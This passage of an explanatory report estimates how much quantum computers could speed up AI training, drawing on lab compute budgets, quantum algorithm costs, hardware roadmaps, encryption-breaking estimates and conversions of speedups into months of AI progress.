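The OpenAI estimate is rough. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research computing to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. With four years, the total would be $7 billion, and the final runs would make up about 7% of it. The cost of those runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 processors, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per processor-hour, which together give a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion.

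These are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments use processors less efficiently than a long training run does, because jobs fail and machines wait between tests. If experiments and other research ran at half the efficiency of final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 17.5% of its research operations instead of 9.6%.

Serving users cost OpenAI another $1.8 billion in 2024, about a quarter of its total computing bill. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent a similar proportion on serving users in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing, at most 27% of it to serve paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, but gives no separate figure for training.

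AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the leading company will use 20% of its compute for synthetic data, 35% for large experiments and 20% for training runs. Evaluation is harder to separate from the other uses because developers test models throughout their experiments and training.

### The growth of reinforcement learning

The share of a final run's compute that goes to post-training (reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining) has changed quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 2.788 million processor-hours to train its V3 model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Only 5,000 of those hours, under 0.2%, went to post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models at that time used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining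 as for post-training.

Developers then scaled up reinforcement learning. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that xAI used ten times as much compute on it for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the software company Cursor spent more compute on post-training this coding model than was used to pretrain its base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that additional training and reinforcement learning took 85% of the compute. These are Cursor's own claims, and Composer 2.5 starts from another developer's open model. A company that pretrains its own largest model may divide its compute differently.

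Experiments with small models suggest a lower share. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best split of a fixed compute budget put about 20% into reinforcement learning for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are over a thousand times larger, so the trend may not hold for them.

Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating the text of the model's attempts at a task. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time for one update. In the paper's own tests, it took 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with longer chains of reasoning. All these figures come from systems that wait for every attempt to finish before updating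 the weights, so they include time when some processors sit idle while others complete the longest attempts.

### Candidate methods for each use

The table rates the quantum methods proposed for each use of compute. "Plausible" means a large fault-tolerant quantum computer of a design foreseeable today might help. "Possible in principle" means the method needs fewer steps than a classical one but would require far faster quantum hardware to save time. "None known" means no published method would save time on models of realistic size.

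| Use of compute | Candidate quantum method | Main obstacle | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Grover search over settings and designs | Each call contains a complete training run | Possible in principle |
| Pretraining | Many updates as one linear system; faster matrix products | Preparing gradients and reading out weights | None known |
| Reinforcement learning, generating attempts | Amplitude amplification | Each call runs the whole model and the checker | Possible in principle |
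| Reinforcement learning, updating weights | Same as for pretraining | Same as for pretraining | None known |
| Synthetic text and code | Amplitude amplification, to find examples that pass a check | Each call runs the whole model and the checker | Possible in principle |
| Synthetic data about molecules and materials | Quantum simulation | Each machine produces few results | Plausible |
| Evaluation | Amplitude estimation of failure rates | Each call runs the whole model and the grader | Possible in principle |

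Liu and colleagues' proposal has the largest theoretical speedup for pretraining, but Wolf and colleagues calculated that it would become faster than classical training only for networks about a billion times the size of today's models. Even that comparison does not require the two trained models to be equally good.

Another reason experiments are a poor match for quantum computers is that most are much smaller than the final training run, and quantum methods catch up with classical ones only on large problems. Experiments consist largely of training runs, so a method that accelerated training at every size would speed them up too. But a speedup that began only at the size of a frontier model would not apply to most of a laboratory's research computing.

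Amplitude amplification could reduce the number of attempts needed in reinforcement learning, but it returns only successful ones. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used training method, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. If every attempt in a group gets the same score, the group contributes nothing to the update, as Gholipour and colleagues explain. Amplified successes would all get the same score, so the developer would have to mix in ordinary failures. Amplification would be most useful on problems so hard that all the ordinary attempts fail.

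Attempts also vary in length. A conventional system can stop each attempt when the model finishes its answer. In a basic quantum search, attempts of every length share one superposition, and checking which have finished would disturb it, so the circuit must run for as long as the longest permitted attempt.

The candidate for speeding up evaluation is amplitude estimation, a relative of Grover's algorithm that measures how often something happens. If a model fails on 1% of tasks and the developer wants to know this rate to within a tenth of its value, ordinary testing takes about 10,000 runs of the model. Amplitude estimation takes about 600 rounds, each much slower than an ordinary run. Wolf and colleagues also mention that theorists have found asymptotic quantum speedups for formal verification, which tries to prove properties of a network instead of sampling its behaviour.

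### Amdahl's law

A formula named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the fraction of the original time spent on the accelerated part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the whole job originally took one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − f, and the accelerated part now takes f/s.

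If a quantum computer accelerates 30% of the work, the other 70% still takes 0.7 of the original time, so the overall speedup is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times. If it makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the total time falls to 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original, with more than half of that spent on the 10% that was not accelerated, and the overall speedup is about 5.3 times.

The formula works for spending as well as time. With the shares that Denain and Wu estimated, completely free final training runs would stretch each company's research computing budget by these factors:

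| Company and period | Spending on research computing | Share for final training runs | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 1.11 times |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 1.14 times |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 1.29 times |

Speeding up only the text generation in reinforcement learning would do less. If reinforcement learning takes half of a final run and 70% of that half is text generation, then f is 0.35 and the final run can become at most 1.54 times faster. At a success rate of 10%, amplitude amplification halves the number of attempts, so the final run would become only 1.21 times faster even if quantum hardware were as fast as conventional hardware. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, eliminating text generation would free up only about 3% of research computing.

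A proponent can answer that research consists mostly of training. A quantum method that worked for experiments as well as final runs could apply to most of the budget, as in the example with f = 0.9. But it would also have to be faster on small models, where quantum computers are at their greatest disadvantage.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the developer keeps doing the same mix of work. If pretraining became much cheaper, a developer would probably do more of it. The mix has already shifted in recent years. Epoch AI estimates that post-training methods developed around September 2024 let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pretraining. As a result, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.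 Yet OpenAI's total spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, partly because developing the new methods took many experiments.

### Simulations as training data

A quantum computer could also help AI without running any part of the training. Spiropulu and Neven propose using one to simulate molecules or materials, then training a conventional model on the results.

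Such a simulation starts with the positions of the atoms and calculates how their electrons behave. It gives the energy of that arrangement of atoms, which chemists use to predict how stable a substance is and how it will react. The electrons influence one another, so an exact description needs an amplitude for each of their joint arrangements, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

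Ordinary computers therefore use approximations. The most common one, density functional theory, works with the density of electrons at each point in space. It gives good results for many substances, including crystalline silicon, but is less reliable when electrons interact strongly, as they do in some catalysts, magnets and superconductors.

A quantum computer can represent the joint state of the electrons directly and estimate its energy by phase estimation, which HHL also uses. Data transfer is a small problem here, because the input is a short list of atoms and their positions and the output can be a single number. The computer needs a reasonable first guess at the electrons' state, but one may be hard to find for the same substances on which classical methods fail.

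The AI systems that would gain most from quantum computing are neural networks that predict the properties of molecules and materials. They learn from examples that pair an arrangement of atoms with its energy, and can then estimate the energy of a new arrangement in a fraction of a second. More accurate examples would let them avoid errors they would otherwise copy from density functional theory.

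The difficulty is producing enough data. Open Molecules 2025, a dataset from Meta and its research partners, contains over 100 million density functional calculations. If a quantum computer took a day for each molecule, a thousand machines would need about 270 years to produce as many. But a few thousand quantum results could still be useful, because chemists already train models on many fast, approximate calculations and then correct the models with a much smaller number of accurate ones.

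A general-purpose language model would gain much less. A few thousand energies are a tiny addition to trillions of tokens of text, and they contain almost nothing about programming or AI research. The model could use a better chemistry network as a tool, but this would not speed up the language model's training.

The OECD-hosted article *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI* describes this kind of division of labour as the most realistic near-term way to combine quantum computers with AI. Quantum processors would handle specific simulation or optimization tasks, and classical AI models would process and interpret the data. The article also discusses quantum sensors, which detect very small changes in magnetic fields, temperature or motion. They could supply data to AI systems used for medical diagnosis or for monitoring bridges and power plants, but they would not provide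 more text or code for language models either.

In March 2025, D-Wave reported that its quantum annealer had simulated magnetic materials in minutes, and estimated that the supercomputer Frontier would need nearly a million years for the hardest cases. Researchers at the Flatiron Institute in New York and at EPFL in Switzerland soon reproduced some of the smaller or simpler cases on ordinary hardware. D-Wave replied that they had not matched its full set of results.

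In October, Google reported an experiment on its Willow chip that measured how a disturbance spreads through a system of qubits. Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would take 13,000 times as long. Google and its partners also used the method, alongside laboratory measurements, to study two molecules with 15 and 28 atoms. The molecular study was a proof of principle, and classical computers could still do the calculations. Neither company's experiment produced a training set for an AI model.

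### Better chips and power equipment

The other indirect route is to use simulations to improve AI training hardware. Most chip design consists of arranging billions of transistors and wires and checking that the logic works, which does not involve simulating electrons. For much of this work, quantum computers offer quadratic speedups at best. Simulation is more relevant to the materials in a chip, such as the insulating layers inside transistors and the metal in the wires, and to the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits.

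After a simulation identifies a promising material, someone has to make it, test whether it survives years of heat and current, and fit it into a manufacturing process with hundreds of other steps. In 2007 Intel introduced chips in which a hafnium-based material replaced the silicon dioxide in the transistors' insulating layer. This followed about a decade of research, although the material was already known. Automated laboratories might shorten the early stages, but testing reliability and building new production lines would still take time.

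After that, the chips have to reach a data center. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and some of the Google chips it has ordered will arrive between 2028 and 2031. If a quantum computer found a better transistor material today and development took as long as it did for hafnium, the material would come too late for any of these deliveries.

Amdahl's law would also limit the gain, because a better insulator would not speed up the movement of data between chips, which takes much of the time in large training runs. The same limit applies to power equipment, where simulations might lead to better semiconductors for power converters or better superconductors for cables. If a data center lost 10% of its electricity in conversion and distribution, eliminating the loss would let it run about 11% more processors on the same supply.

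New sources of electricity could make a larger difference, but they would take longer to develop. Even with accurate quantum simulations of nuclear fusion, engineers would have to design a reactor, build it, show that it produces power reliably and connect it to a grid before it could supply a data center.

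## When large enough quantum computers could be available

Quantum computers in late 2026 can keep a few logical qubits nearly free of errors, or run a short computation on several dozen noisier ones. Several developers expect to combine the low error rates with the larger number of qubits by about 2029. Whether such machines could help train AI depends more on how many operations they can perform, and how fast, than on how many logical qubits they have.

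### Hardware at the end of 2026

Google and IBM make their qubits from superconducting circuits on a chip. Quantinuum uses trapped ions, which are electrically charged atoms. QuEra, Atom Computing and Oratomic use neutral atoms held in laser beams. Unlike superconducting circuits, which are fixed in place, ions and neutral atoms can be moved during a computation, so qubits that start far apart can interact directly.

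The lowest error rate so far comes from Helios, Quantinuum's 98-ion machine. In October 2026 the company reported about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking, compared with 772 per million for Google's Willow chip, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. These figures are for logical qubits that only have to store information. *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that a simple operation between two logical qubits on Helios failed about seven times per 100,000 uses. At that rate, an error is likely within about 14,000 operations.

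How quickly the errors fell may matter more than the record itself. The team built logical qubits from 7, 19 and 37 ions, and each step up in size cut the error rate about twelvefold (Quantinuum, 2026). If this continued, six or seven more steps would bring the rate down to about one in a trillion. Each logical qubit would then take 271 to 331 ions, if the sizes kept following the pattern of the first three. This agrees with Quantinuum's projection of 100 such qubits from about 30,000 ions, roughly 300 times as many as Helios has.

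In December 2026, Quantinuum announced a computation on Helios in which graphics processors interpreted the error measurements fast enough to guide later steps. The computation included seven decisions that depended on earlier measurements. SciTechDaily's *Physicists Perform “Quantum Surgery” To Fix Errors While Computing* (2026) describes how a group at ETH Zurich performed an operation between two logical qubits on a superconducting chip while correcting errors.

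IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago used far more logical qubits. In July they ran a sampling task on 70 of them, with 2,415 operations between pairs of logical qubits and 468 T-gates. Logical errors were ten times rarer than physical ones. The experiment used the encoding to detect errors, although IBM calls this error correction. A user who can only detect errors has to discard faulty runs, and the share of clean runs shrinks exponentially as the computation gets longer.

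Neutral-atom machines are the easiest to enlarge. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) describes a 448-atom system that combined the main elements of fault-tolerant computing for the first time. Atom Computing (2026) reported in June that it had sustained error correction over many rounds, with fewer errors as the code grew. A Caltech group has trapped 6,100 atoms but has not yet computed with them.

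Quantum computers that use neutral atoms or ions are much slower than those that use superconducting circuits. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) put a round of error checking at about 1 microsecond for superconducting machines and 100 microseconds or longer for atoms and ions. A recent neutral-atom experiment took several milliseconds per round, though its designers had not tried to make it fast.

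### Roadmaps and earlier targets

IBM has published the most specific plan. In June 2025 it promised a machine by 2029 with 200 logical qubits that could run 100 million operations, and one in 2033 with 2,000 logical qubits that could run a billion. The rule of thumb that Wakeham used for PennyLane gives only 64 logical qubits for 2033, far fewer than even IBM's 2029 machine would have.

Quantinuum expects its first universal fault-tolerant computer, Apollo, to be available by 2029, and said in 2024 that Apollo would have hundreds of logical qubits. In 2021, Google set a goal of building a useful error-corrected machine with about a million physical qubits by 2029. Oratomic, a company that Caltech physicists and others launched in March, aims to build a fault-tolerant machine by the end of the decade (Oratomic, 2026). Its chief executive, Dolev Bluvstein, calls this "quite plausible, although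 not guaranteed".

The US Department of Energy is inviting proposals for machines with at least 100 logical qubits that can perform hundreds of millions of fault-tolerant operations. FedScoop's *Oak Ridge teams up with IBM, AMD to launch quantum error correction* reports an increase of about 230-fold in the hardest operations over current experiments. If the starting point is IBM's 468 T-gates, a 230-fold increase would be around 100,000 T-gates.

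Earlier targets have a mixed record. In 2020 IBM promised a chip with more than 1,000 qubits by 2023, and it delivered one. In 2022 it planned a system with over 4,000 qubits for 2025, but it dropped that target in favour of smaller chips with lower error rates, such as the 156-qubit processor that ran Multiverse Computing's adapter for Llama. Google has three years left to meet its target of a million qubits, and its Willow chip has 105. Google also started a neutral-atom programme in March 2026.

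The number of logical qubits has grown faster than many physicists expected. The record in November 2024 was 24 entangled logical qubits, according to Live Science's *New quantum computing milestone smashes entanglement world record*. IBM reached 70 20 months later, though the two experiments used different encodings and are hard to compare. Mikhail Lukin, who leads the Harvard work and co-founded QuEra, now expects large fault-tolerant machines "at least in some form" by the end of the decade. He estimates in Harvard OTD's *Building useful quantum computers in our direct line of sight* that this is five to ten years earlier than previously expected.

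### Falling estimates for breaking encryption

Physicists have studied the requirements of Shor's algorithm more thoroughly than those of almost any other large quantum computation. Most estimates are for breaking two widely used forms of encryption, RSA-2048 and 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC-256). Breaking RSA-2048 means factoring a 2,048-bit number. ECC-256, which protects Bitcoin and much web traffic, relies on a related problem with much shorter keys, so breaking it takes a smaller machine.

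*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) gives the modern baseline for the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) reduced that number about twentyfold. In early 2026, a group in Sydney proposed a design called Pinnacle that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson called it serious work and found the claim plausible, though he had not verified the details. In March, Google published a new estimate for elliptic curves at the same time as Oratomic published its own in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

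| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1 microsecond |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 1 microsecond |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 98,000 | 1 month | 1 microsecond |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | ECC-256 | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 1 microsecond |
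| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | 1 millisecond |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | ECC-256 | 26,000 | 10 days | 1 millisecond |
| Cain and colleagues, smaller design | ECC-256 | 12,000 | 264 days | 1 millisecond |

Gidney's reduction had three main causes. The first was better arithmetic. The 2019 method needed about three logical qubits per bit of the number being factored, or 6,200 in total. The new method calculates remainders modulo many small primes and keeps only the leading 33 bits of the result, so it needs only 1,399. Three French researchers had found this approach in 2024, but their version took 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced that to 6.5 billion.

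The second was denser storage. Most of the logical qubits are idle at any moment, and an extra layer of error checks lets the machine store each idle one in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. The third was magic state cultivation, which allowed smaller factories.

Much of the reduction in qubits came from running the computation for longer. The 2019 design used 20 million qubits for 8 hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. Gidney's design uses about 900,000 qubits for five days, which is still around 107 million qubit-hours.

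Gidney saw no way to save another factor of ten with the same physical assumptions, but the 2026 estimates for RSA-2048 changed those assumptions. They use different error-correcting codes, called qLDPC codes, which check groups of qubits that may be far apart. One of Cain and colleagues' codes stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms, or about 3.6 atoms per logical qubit, not counting the atoms that perform checks and computations. Neutral atoms suit these codes because distant atoms can be moved next to each other. Pinnacle would need superconducting chips in which each qubit connects to ten others, and Babbush and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated even seven connections per qubit in such a device.

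Oratomic's figures also depend on hardware that nobody has built. Cain and colleagues assume that a round takes 1 millisecond, several times faster than in the experiment they cite, and their shortest running times assume many logical operations in parallel. The machine would have to correct errors continuously for days or weeks, which no group has done, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026). Mark Saffman, a physicist at the neutral-atom company Infleqtion, told the magazine that he would like to see a million rounds on a smaller system first. Jeff Thompson, who runs another competitor, Logiqal, told TIME that it is "very easy" to shrink the computer "if you just assume better qubits" (Ostrovsky, 2026, *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*).

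A machine built to break encryption could run other algorithms, so better error-correcting codes and more efficient magic-state production would also help quantum training methods. But the improved arithmetic applies only to factoring, and the codes mainly save qubits, whereas the training proposals are limited by running time.

### Logical qubits, operations and speed

The number of logical qubits is a poor guide to what a machine can do, as a comparison of several computations shows:

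| Computation | Logical qubits | T-gates or Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's sampling experiment, July 2026 | 70 | 468 |
| Classification with less memory than a classical machine | Under 60 | Grows with the dataset |
| Breaking ECC-256 | 1,200 to 1,450 | 70 to 90 million |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | About 1,400 | 6.5 billion |
| 100 training updates for 1,000 weights, one run of the linear solver | 37 for the solution, plus working space | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

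IBM's machine already has enough logical qubits for the memory advantage that Zhao and colleagues proved. But even Markidis's nine-qubit test of their method needed a circuit hundreds of thousands of layers deep. A machine that can detect errors but not correct them would almost never finish a circuit that deep without an error.

The training proposal needs far fewer logical qubits to hold its solution than code-breaking does. But based on the gate count that Wolf and colleagues calculated, it needs about 80 million times as many resource-intensive gates as breaking RSA-2048. IBM's 2033 machine, with its billion operations, would complete one 500-millionth of a single run.

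Better error correction can make such long computations reliable without a huge number of extra qubits. Each part of Gidney's computation runs for about 12 hours on up to 1,600 logical qubits, which gives about 7 × 10¹³ opportunities for an error. He therefore aims for an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per logical qubit per round of error correction. The training run, with perhaps 100 logical qubits, would need a rate of around 10⁻²². If Quantinuum's twelvefold improvement continued at every step, reaching Gidney's target would take about 470 ions per logical qubit, and reaching 10⁻²² about 1,140.

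Speed is much harder to increase. Babbush and colleagues assume a superconducting machine completes a Toffoli gate every 15 microseconds. At that rate for T-gates, the training run would take about 240,000 years. The smaller neutral-atom design takes a quarter of a second per Toffoli gate, and at that rate the run would take 4 billion years.

Running gates in parallel greatly speeds up some algorithms, and it accounts for most of the difference between 264 days and 10 days in Oratomic's estimates for ECC-256. The linear solver gains less because it makes 4 × 10¹⁴ simulation calls one after another. Even if the machine performed all the gates within each call at once, in 15 microseconds, the calls would take about 190 years. The newer solver might reduce a run to about 10¹² T-gates, or 200 days at 15 microseconds each, but reading out the weights would take hundreds of thousands of such runs.

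### Independent forecasts

Expert surveys cover code-breaking machines, not machines for AI training. In the best known, Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts estimated the chance that a quantum computer will be able to break standard encryption. On average they gave 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen, the highest figures in the survey's seven editions. PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026) dates the report to 9 March 2026, so the respondents had not seen the Google and Oratomic papers that appeared three weeks later. Several experts told TIME that those results could significantly shorten the wait.

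Project Eleven (2026), a company that works to protect cryptocurrencies from quantum attack, forecasts a code-breaking machine in 2033, with an optimistic date of 2030 and a pessimistic one of 2042. The preprint *Quantum Horizon* (2026) estimates that the best machines of 2026 have at most about a hundred logical qubits and regards 2035 as optimistic.

Google and the internet company Cloudflare both aim to replace vulnerable encryption by 2029, six years before the US government's deadline. Such deadlines are precautions and don't necessarily reflect when the organizations setting them expect a large enough quantum computer. Gidney, for example, supports phasing out the old encryption after 2030 because he prefers security that doesn't depend on progress being slow, but he writes that he doesn't expect large enough quantum computers by then.

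Useful simulations of molecules, which could supply training data for chemistry models, may become possible around the same time as code-breaking. Quantinuum and SoftBank expect that in the 2030s quantum computers will reach the accuracy chemists need, according to a timeline reported in PostQuantum's *Latest Quantum Research & Methods News* (2026).

Dates for training can only be extrapolated. IBM's plan implies ten times as many operations every four years. If that pace continued after 2033, a machine could complete a single run of the training proposal in about 2045 with the newer solver, or in about 2068 with the solver in the published estimate. These dates are for 1,000 weights and assume that machines become fast enough to finish such long runs in a reasonable time. A breakthrough in algorithms could bring the dates forward, as happened with factoring.

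### AI in quantum research

AI is already helping to design quantum computers, and Oratomic's work is the clearest example. Robert Huang, an author of that work, told TIME that the team's key algorithms at first performed about 1,000 times too poorly for the design to work. He then tried OpenEvolve, an open-source tool in which language models propose changes to a program, test them and build on the most successful ones. The tool combined earlier results in ways the team had not considered. According to Quanta Magazine, it found both the dense error-correcting code and an efficient decoder, the program that works out which errors have occurred.

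Huang thinks his team would probably have tried a few ideas and given up without AI. His co-author John Preskill says people still drove the research by asking the right questions and guiding the AI towards useful answers. The team then spent months verifying the result. Their account comes from interviews, because the draft paper doesn't mention the use of AI.

Neural networks can also serve as decoders. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team receives $12 million in federal funds to advance quantum computing* (2026) reports that one described by Lukin and colleagues in April 2026 cut error rates by up to 17 times compared with existing decoders and ran thousands of times faster. On Willow, where each enlargement of the grid halved the error rate, a 17-fold improvement would reduce errors about as much as four enlargements. The federal money will pay for AI models that learn which errors matter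 most for a particular scientific problem and design codes for it. Nvidia and Anthropic are among the partners.

*Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, from The Vanguard USA, describes the broadest test of AI-designed circuits so far, an October 2026 preprint from Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra. The researchers gave written specifications for eight building blocks of quantum algorithms to Claude Mythos 5, which wrote each circuit as a Python program. An automatic evaluator checked each circuit and scored it by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of gates. In seven of the eight tasks, Claude's circuit used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published design. The scores improved by factors ranging from 4.1 for a chemistry routine to over 9,100 for a decoder in an optimization algorithm. In the eighth task, a step in breaking elliptic-curve encryption,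 one design used 17 times fewer gates than the smallest earlier circuit but 12% more qubits.

Nobody has run these circuits on quantum hardware, and the preprint hasn't been peer-reviewed yet. The evaluator tested them on sample inputs, which doesn't prove that they work on every input. The score also doesn't account for error correction or the time needed to move qubits. Still, savings on this scale used to take much longer. Human researchers took eight years to cut the estimated number of Toffoli gates needed to simulate an iron-sulfur cluster in an enzyme from 50 trillion to 340 million.

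Far fewer people have worked on circuits for training neural networks, so AI might find large savings there too. But even with a better circuit, training would still need readout and a classical gradient. AI has done less to speed up the slowest part of the work, which is building lasers, chips and control systems that run for weeks without failing. When Oratomic's machine works, Huang plans to run Shor's algorithm on it first. He told Quanta Magazine that he then wants to use it to speed up machine learning, with a method he has not yet published.

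## What a speedup would do to the pace of AI progress

The faster AI is already progressing, the fewer months a given training speedup saves, because developers would soon have reached the same point without it.

### Compute overhang without new ideas

Sevilla and Moreno base their comparison with a compute overhang on how computer science usually advances. Researchers define a problem precisely, solve it in theory, write a slow program, and finally write a practical one. For chess, this took 47 years, from Claude Shannon's 1950 paper to Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. Quantum algorithms have helped only with problems that researchers had already defined. Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case where quantum computing had led to a new way of stating a problem, and they expected none in AI. But quantum computing might make it practical to use some AI methods that developers had rejected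 as too slow.

*Quantum Computing*, a longer 2019 report by Sevilla, adds that quantum routines work best as isolated subroutines, so he expected programmers to call them as a service without redesigning their software. Deep learning took off when parallel processors became powerful enough, and Sevilla asks whether quantum computers could do the same for older methods that need samples from complicated probability distributions. But he notes that the brain does not seem to use quantum speedups, which suggests that they are hard to exploit or of little use for general intelligence.

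Quantum annealing is closely related to quantum search, so there is no strong reason to expect more than a quadratic speedup from it. This weakens the objection that annealing could matter more than Grover's algorithm and could favour kinds of machine learning built around small, hard optimization problems. Sevilla and Moreno themselves raise a better objection, which is that hardware influences which AI designs succeed. A quantum computer could therefore change the direction of research even if it supplied no new ideas.

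Later results have weakened the idea of an overhang. Dequantization removed many of the exponential speedups that researchers hoped for in 2019, and no published method would speed up the pretraining of a realistic model. A large quantum computer would therefore give AI developers very little usable training compute today. The claim about ideas also needs some qualification, because Tang found a fast classical algorithm by studying a quantum one. AI developers can use insights of that kind without a quantum computer.

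### Converting a speedup into months

Suppose that training compute grows by a factor of g every year and a quantum computer multiplies it once by S. Ordinary growth would have supplied the same factor after t months, where g^(t/12) = S. Solving for t gives

months gained = 12 · ln(S) / ln(g)

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far AI can speed up its own development, gives estimates of g. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Each year, better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. If g is 5 for compute alone, it is 15 for "effective compute", which counts both gains.

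| Case | Overall speedup (S) | Months gained, g = 5 | Months gained, g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs become free, at OpenAI's 2024 proportions | 1.11 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Amplitude amplification halves the attempts in reinforcement learning | 1.21 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| All training compute doubles | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% of the work becomes ten times faster | 5.3 | 12 | 7 |
| All training compute rises tenfold | 10 | 17 | 10 |
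| All training compute rises a thousandfold | 1,000 | 52 | 31 |

The first, second and fourth cases use the speedups calculated earlier with Amdahl's law. No known quantum method would deliver any of these speedups on foreseeable hardware.

The effect also depends on how a developer uses the speedup. The first row assumes that OpenAI would spend the money saved on more research of the same kind. If its final run became ten times faster, it could instead train with ten times as much compute for the same money, and the tenfold row would apply. But the larger run would be worthwhile only with enough data and experiments to support it. If the model were also larger, it would cost more to run for every user.

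The formula assumes steady growth, but a quantum speedup would be worth more if conventional growth had slowed. If chip production or electricity limited compute growth to one doubling a year, a twofold speedup would be worth 12 months and a tenfold one 40, ignoring algorithmic progress. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, it is unclear how long exponential growth in computing can continue.

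It also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has mainly benefited large training runs. In an extreme version of their model, new algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough compute to use them. In that case, if compute were the limit, a tenfold speedup would be worth 17 months of progress, even though algorithms were also improving.

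AI progress has recently outpaced these historical rates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. At twice the historical pace, every figure in the last column of the table halves, so a tenfold speedup would equal about five months of progress.

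### One-time and growing gains

A one-time speedup brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, so takeoff starts earlier but lasts just as long. Takeoff itself gets faster only if the speedup keeps growing. For example, if quantum computers doubled effective compute every year on top of its usual growth, g would rise from 15 to 30, and progress would be about 26% faster for as long as this continued.

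The linear-equations method for training would give a one-time gain of at most a hundredfold, equal to 34 months of progress at g = 5 or 20 months at g = 15. But it would approach that limit only on networks vastly larger than today's.

Quantum search could in theory give a growing gain, because the number of candidates a machine can search in a fixed time increases with the square of its speed. IBM plans a tenfold increase in the length of the computations its machines can run between 2029 and 2033, which averages about 1.8 times a year. If speed rose at the same rate, which IBM hasn't promised, each year's machines could search about 3.2 times as many candidates in the same time as the previous year's. This growth would end when the machines reached the speed limits of error correction, and they would start far behind conventional processors.

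Long running times limit both kinds of gain. Even with the newer solver, one run of the linear-equations method for only 1,000 weights would take about 200 days on a fast superconducting machine. If AI were advancing at twice its historical pace, it would make as much progress in those 200 days as it used to make in 13 months. Researchers would also have to test a new training method on small models before using it to train an expensive one.

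Developers who used quantum computers would still need chips and power. Quantum error correction runs on conventional processors, so it would compete with AI for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. A fleet of quantum computers would also need sites and electricity, in some cases more than the processors it replaced, as the estimate for Bitcoin mining showed.

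### Feedback loops in AI research

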